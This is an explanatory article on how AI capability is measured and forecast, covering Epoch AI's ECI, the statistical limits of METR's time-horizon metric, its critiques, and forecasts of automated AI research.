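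The interval does not cover errors that affect many benchmarks in the same direction. If a laboratory trains its models on tasks like those in most of the 41 benchmarks, the models' ECI scores will rise by more than their usefulness, and the interval will not reflect the difference. Averaging over benchmarks also does not help measure work that none of them tests.

A single number also can't show that a model is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Epoch AI has found a second dimension along which models differ. At the same level of overall ability, some models are stronger at agent tasks and weaker at mathematics and vision, and Anthropic's models tend to have this profile. This helps to explain why Claude Opus 4.5 impressed programmers more than GPT-5.2 did, despite its lower ECI.

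The assumption fails even more clearly when people are compared with models. Most adults can solve the simpler ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on those puzzles. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so an ECI score can't be used to compare a model with a person.

### METR's time horizon

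METR's scale uses human performance as its unit but covers a much narrower range of work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures task length. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a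 half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR relies mostly on expert estimates.

A model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one for the success rate on a task of length t:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is the same curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of h as the model's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI infers it from how well models do.

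Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two values imply a β of almost exactly 1, so its predicted success rate on a task of t minutes is about 59/(59 + t). This formula gives 80% for a 15-minute task, 40% for a 90-minute task and 25% for a three-hour task.

shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that Claude 3.7 succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, and on none at tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve underestimated the model's success on the first group and overestimated it on the second, and the 59-minute estimate is a compromise between them. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests.

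A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and an agent can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

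The scale's great advantage is its range. Lee lists horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon grew about 21,600-fold from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, or a little over 14 doublings in seven years. A twofold error in any one of these numbers would hardly affect the overall trend.

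### The doubling time from 2025 to late 2026

In the 2025 paper, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the original set of 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, many of which had been confusing or easy to pass by a shortcut. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table compares the two versions and shows the yearly growth that each doubling time implies.

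| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.0 | Growth per year, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for the models before GPT-4. For recent years, the new tasks made progress look considerably faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The models were the same, so a reader who saw only the new doubling time could have mistaken the change of tasks for faster AI progress.

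The choice of starting year matters even more. With the same version of the suite, yearly growth since 2024 is almost five times yearly growth since 2019. Progress may well have sped up, but the estimate for the shorter period is based on fewer models.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues, who had extended the evaluation again, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, such as the judgement tasks on which models did poorly. The report also introduces its own index, the MCI.

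The new doubling time, around 110 days, is about half the one in the 2025 paper. It lies between the two recent figures from version 1.1, so it is not evidence that progress accelerated again during 2026. It supports the view that progress since 2023 or 2024 has been faster than the long-run trend, although the tasks have changed again.

### Why the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by resampling. A program draws a new suite at random from the existing tasks and attempts, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the interval reflects how much the horizon varies.

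A weaker model fails many tasks in every resampled suite, and these failures show the task lengths at which it stops succeeding. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. When a resampled suite left out a few of the long tasks it had failed, almost no failures remained to lower the curve, and the estimated horizon rose sharply. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

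When an ordinary benchmark saturates, the top models' scores cluster just below 100%, but on METR's benchmark they spread out because the time horizon has no maximum. Saturation therefore produced large, uncertain gains in early 2026 that are easy to mistake for a breakthrough. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

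The interval does not account for several choices METR made in its analysis. One is to fit a curve that predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Occasional failures on those tasks therefore count heavily and flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

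METR tried other changes too:

- Eleven other ways of fitting the success rates generally gave lower 50% horizons for recent models, by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on five public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizon by 25% to 40%. The longest tasks in the suite are likely to include some whose lengths METR has overestimated, and these affect the strongest models most.

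METR had also just corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Most of the reasonable alternatives give a lower 50% horizon, so 12 hours was probably too high, but their estimates generally stay within the interval. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest because both models attempted the same tasks. Even so, METR (2026) sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

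In May 2026 METR added a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can set aside a month.

### Messy work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the harshest critique of the time horizon, relies largely on METR's own data. In its 2025 paper, METR scored its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors that make a task more like real work, such as a changing environment or mistakes that the agent can't undo. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin argues should have been the paper's main finding.

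METR acknowledges on its method page that agents did worse on messier tasks and that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. In the paper, it argued that models had improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the task set, so the trend might hold for realistic work even if the level of performance did not. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, which accounts for part of the low success rate. But a program could grade even the messier tasks, so results on them are weak evidence about work that only a person can judge.

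Time horizons also vary by type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. A figure such as "a 12-hour time horizon" is therefore incomplete without the type of task. METR found exponential growth in the other fields too, which weakens the objection that the pattern is unique to software.

### Few tasks, on familiar subjects

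During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four hours. As shash42 points out, the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon noticeably.

METR had also published the tasks' subjects, which were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning. A laboratory that wanted a higher time horizon could buy training tasks on the same subjects. It might also do so without thinking of METR, because laboratories want to sell these skills. In that case the horizon measures progress on the work that laboratories are trying hardest to improve, and progress on other work may be slower.

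The post also suggested that METR's choice of curve more or less guaranteed an exponential trend. METR staff replied in the comments, and one of them fitted a different curve and still got exponential growth. A reader got a similar trend with a method that assumed no particular curve, and shash42 largely conceded the point. But one of the METR paper's main authors agreed that the number and choice of tasks were among the time horizon's most serious limitations.

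Witkin raises the related problem of contamination. About a third of the task families he could identify in the largest part of the suite had public solutions. METR later compared horizons with and without the public tasks, and for most models the 50% horizon changed by only 5% to 10%. So memorised answers are unlikely to explain the trend, but this comparison cannot detect the kind of targeted training that shash42 describes.

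### Whose hours the scale counts

The human completion times come from people who were new to the code they worked on. When METR tested models on problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. If that ratio applied, a 12-hour task would take someone who knows the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

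METR responds that its hours are those a new employee or an outside contractor would need, and that readers should interpret the horizon accordingly. This definition is reasonable, but many people who quote the horizon have an experienced employee in mind, and under that reading it greatly overstates the model's ability.

Witkin also objects to how METR recruited and paid these people. METR found them mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Each task had about three successful attempts, but only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so the others could make more money by working slowly.

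If the times were all too long by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every model's horizon equally and leave the doubling time unchanged. METR relies on this argument when it describes the slope of the trend as more important than any one horizon. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. If experts were five times faster on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, the horizon would have doubled every 6.8 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, instead of every 4.7. If they were 18 times faster on the longest tasks, it would have doubled every 10.5 months. Growth would still be exponential in this deliberately unfavourable case, but less than half as fast.

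Ignoring failed human attempts, as METR does, has the opposite effect, because it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis also carried uncertainty in the human times through to the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

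That is good support for METR's emphasis on the trend, but the analysis could not test whether more skilled people had tended to take on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Another weakness is that in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

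### Whether human time measures difficulty

The time a person needs for a task might be a poor guide to how hard the task is for models, even if that time is measured perfectly. For example, a computer can almost instantly multiply two long numbers that would take a person minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the connection between human time and difficulty for models using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve to how that difficulty changed with human time.

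Across the whole suite, tasks that took people longer were harder for models, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did.

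One possible reason is that much of the time recorded for short tasks had nothing to do with their difficulty. METR observed that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, its human testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore have required little improvement. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour the following February, so models crossed most of the flat stretch in nine months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks may bring new flat or steep stretches, which METR's standard curve would not show. METR itself considers human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty, and ranks this with the choice of tasks among the largest sources of uncertainty.

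Nguyen and Fithian also connected METR's scale with Epoch AI's by calculating a plain ability score for each model, similar to an ECI score but based only on METR's tasks. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic chart. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is therefore much the same finding as an ability score that rises by the same number of points each year, expressed in different units.

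The same progress looks much smaller in raw scores. A reader of shash42's post noted that o3 succeeded on about 66% of METR's original suite, GPT-5 on 70% and Opus 4.5 on 75%, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 was double that of GPT-5 and triple that of o3. The five-point gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 should count as a doubling only if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much to the user, which neither scale measures.

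## How future capability is forecast from these signals

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI have both risen steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate their trends. To predict how models will perform at work, forecasters must also estimate how much test results overstate what models can do in practice, and judge whether progress will continue at its present pace.

### Extending the time horizon

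If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 10 for the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and about 3.3 for METR's older figure of seven months.

In a 2025 paper, METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 3.8 doublings short of that. If the horizon for real work is always ten times shorter than the horizon on tests, closing that gap would take another 3.3 doublings, a delay of 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. The horizon for real work would still grow at the same rate as the horizon on tests.

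If the gap widens, the forecast slope is too steep. For example, if the gap starts at a factor of ten and doubles every year, the faster rate gives a horizon for real work that grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold. The table shows when models would reach month-long tasks in each case.

| Horizon for real work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on tests | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
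| Always ten times shorter | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten times shorter at first, with the gap doubling yearly | Early 2029 | Early 2036 |

The forecast's starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to 13 months of progress at the faster rate.

METR's tasks are much cleaner than most real work, so a gap between performance on the two is almost certain. There is less evidence on whether that gap is constant. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures, but Epoch AI notes that they have grown at about the same rate, so that gap has been roughly constant. At 3.6 months per doubling, computer use is 19 to 24 months behind. For code, METR's maintainer study was too small to show whether the gap between passing tests and acceptable work was widening.

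### Whether progress has sped up

The choice between 3.6 and seven months matters more than anything else in the table's first row, so forecasters need to know whether the recent pace is a lasting change. Epoch AI examined this in April 2026 using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI fitted each curve only to data before a cutoff and scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

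On every measure except WeirdML, a single straight-line trend since 2023 did worse than the alternatives. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

This supports using the recent slope instead of the long-run average, but it does not show whether the slope is still getting steeper. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and they give very different forecasts for a few years ahead. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

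One reason to expect a slowdown is that laboratories could at first expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it used so little of their computing budget. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted early in the year that in 2026 or 2027 growth would slow from tenfold a year, once this training made up a sizeable share of spending. There was no sign of this in November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months.

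### An S-curve and the results since

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth. The paper fitted METR's horizons for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had claimed that a sigmoid would put this point far in the future.

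The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. The comparison favors the sigmoid because the two curves were not fitted and tested on the same scale. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling from two minutes to four counts as much as doubling from two hours to four. Ge and colleagues measured error on the horizon itself, which gives the few newest models most of the weight. They note that the two curves are not directly comparable, and that they tested the fit on the same data they used to make it.

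Later results don't fit the curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the curve's inflection date, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. METR's revised task suite raised GPT-5's figure by 55%, which would lift the ceiling to about seven hours. Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, measured 12 hours. Its uncertainty interval extended down to five hours, so that result alone didn't rule out the curve, but tenfold yearly growth up to November does.

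The paper's other model, which is harder to dismiss, treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, each with its own sigmoid. Base-model ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the contribution of reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so under this model the horizon can never grow more than fourfold from its June 2026 level. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach that limit by mid-January 2027. Testing this will require longer tasks than those in METR's 2026 suite, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

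Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. Their broader argument still holds even though their curve failed. They attribute recent growth to the introduction of reasoning, much as Epoch AI does, and conclude that exponential growth will continue only if further breakthroughs follow when the gains from reasoning run out.

### Forecasts of particular tasks

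Some forecasters predict when a model will do a given piece of work without using the index. In a February 2026 trial at Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave probabilities that an agent would succeed at each task by particular dates. The agent succeeded if its first attempt was good enough for Ho to use, except that the article task allowed two rounds of comments.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
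|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | Working page with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to repair | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | Main text copied, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho could use METR's trend for the web interface because it is a well-defined software task that would take a person several days. He had no trend to extend for the article, so he relied on what he calls "vibes-based forecasting". He finds writing an article easier than building the interface, but expects models to take longer to learn to write one. Good writing is hard to score automatically, and the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writers on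 roughly half as much. Code is therefore an easier and more profitable target for laboratories.

Even if models could do all of these tasks, Ho would not expect to lose his job immediately. If a model wrote better podcast questions than the staff, for example, the staff would still have to follow up on a guest's answers during the recording. People usually discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so forecasts that treat a job as just its known tasks tend to predict its automation too early.

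Models still fell short on similar work at Epoch AI in November, which is consistent with Ho's low probabilities. But this is little evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because someone who had put the chances at 1% or 30% would also have expected them to fall short.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR proved wrong much sooner. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a little in case the faster recent trend continued.

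Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours the next month, so only one more doubling in ten months would bring the horizon to the January median. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That would require a doubling every 3.3 months, slightly faster than the trend METR later reported.

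Cotra considered the 12-hour estimate very noisy, so she also looked at the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 had solved at least once. She also had a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster. Debugging a single test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into parts. If agents can do 80-hour tasks consistently, some of them might manage a larger project by dividing it among the others. Cotra doubted that this would work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and splitting up a six-month job well might itself take two months.

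Nobody can score the revised guess properly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the task suite as nearly saturated that winter, and the figure of about 80 hours for December is only an extrapolation from METR's trend. A forecast tied to a benchmark can become impossible to resolve when progress is faster than the benchmark's makers expected.

### Panels and scenarios

Forecasts from many people are easier to score, provided that the questions have clear answers. AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, collected such forecasts in a survey about AI developments in 2025. Respondents predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, and also significantly underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

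The same forecasters overestimated progress on one benchmark, underestimated it on another and greatly underestimated sales. Faults in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the error on that benchmark, since OpenAI later found serious problems in about 16% of its tasks. Expertise does not guarantee accuracy either, since the specialists who made forecasts for METR's 2025 trial got even the direction of the effect wrong.

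AI 2027, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a detailed scenario. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and makes numerical predictions along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared those predictions with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months. With data up to July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%.

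Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. On METR's 80% time horizon, the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo are grading their own work, though they disclosed the error and published the full list of predictions.

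### Models that combine tests and experience

The AI Futures Project also maintains a mathematical model of how AI might automate its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the current version. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Hardware spending increases the computing power, and research improves the software. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and later more of the choice of experiments, a skill called research taste. That speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. Each forecaster supplies ranges for the parameters, and the software simulates many futures using values drawn from those ranges.

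An early milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No benchmark measures this, so the original model needed a parameter for the time horizon at which the milestone would occur, to relate test results to real work. Daniel Kokotajlo first set it at three years of human work with 80% success. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he lowered it to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. He also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

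The change from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. It was based on an impression of how good Opus 4.6 was. The forecast depends even more on how much easier each doubling is than the last. With the default values of the December version, making every doubling equally hard delayed the Automated Coder's predicted arrival to 2042. Even a complex model's forecast can therefore depend on one or two judgements that nobody has measured.

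By August 2026 the group had added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

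This avoids having to decide how long a horizon is long enough, but it makes the forecast depend on what programmers report. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at about 4. If they were right, only 13 months remained. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey and found that the results were little evidence of the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and how inaccurately people answer such questions.

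*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR's Thomas Kwa, presents a simpler model with only eight parameters. It assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, and it leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste. Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions, but the median simulation still reaches more than 99% automation of AI research and development in late 2032, and in most simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The 2032 date is not directly comparable with the mid-2028 date for the Automated Coder, which is a lesser achievement.

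### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These models require an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and until late 2026 outsiders could only guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed estimate by an outside group with access to a laboratory's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the evidence included employee surveys and results for unreleased models.

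METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public part of its evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
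|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate.

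METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Most of the evidence for that attribution is secret. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

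Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for the most important step. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The measured part is also limited, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and consist of tasks with clear answers. A doubling on AECI could therefore accompany a smaller change in work that is hard to check.

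METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If overall progress doubled in speed, that would imply a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that computing power and better software both raise capability, but growth in computing power has not sped up, so any speedup must come from software. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of progress, it must now be advancing 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

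Software research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour for a given amount of computing power. Increasing output by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that labour must grow by a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from the internal models.

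The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the assumptions greatly change the calculated figure and METR has found that people tend to overstate such gains. Kwa (2026) makes a more cautious estimate from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose far less than lines of code, which is another reason to doubt it.

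### Forecasts after the assessment

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even under the project's most aggressive parameters, from August, an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. The project now focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo previously put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50%. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

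| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

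The date in the first row comes only from simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. These futures were at the extreme end of the model's range, where its assumptions had received the least scrutiny. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 times in May moved the date later. The rows agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most draw on the same few months of data from one company.

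Tom Davidson, whose own simple model also points to 2027, considers the assessment strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*). The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that extra labour is useless unless computing power grows just as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and some improvements may appear only when laboratories train larger models.

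### The record so far

Few of these forecasts have come due, but there are enough to compare.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI Digest survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | 81% |
| AI Digest survey | Combined AI company revenue in 2025 | About twice the prediction |
| Cotra (January 2026) | 24-hour horizon by end of 2026 | 12 hours by February, then beyond reliable measurement |
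| Single S-curve of Ge and colleagues (February 2026) | Growth slowing since June 2025 | Tenfold yearly growth up to November 2026 |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November | About 1.7, from METR's uncertain estimate |

The forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. Those for 2026 were all too slow, even those from people known for expecting rapid progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But the 2026 misses mostly have one cause, the faster progress at the frontier since late 2025, so they are closer to one error than to several.

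Simple extrapolation can be tested over the same period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. The long-run doubling time of seven months predicts a horizon of three hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, and the recent doubling time of four months predicts seven hours. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval that includes seven but not three. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, but not by enough to make the slower trend fit. Over this year, extrapolating the recent trend was more accurate than extrapolating the long-run trend or relying on judgements that leaned towards it.

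That is one test, from a year when progress sped up, and the same rule would do badly just after a slowdown. It also covers only performance on METR's tasks. For real work, the forecasts with clear answers come from Ho, who assigns even odds to dates between late 2027 and early 2029, and from METR's survey respondents, who predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027.
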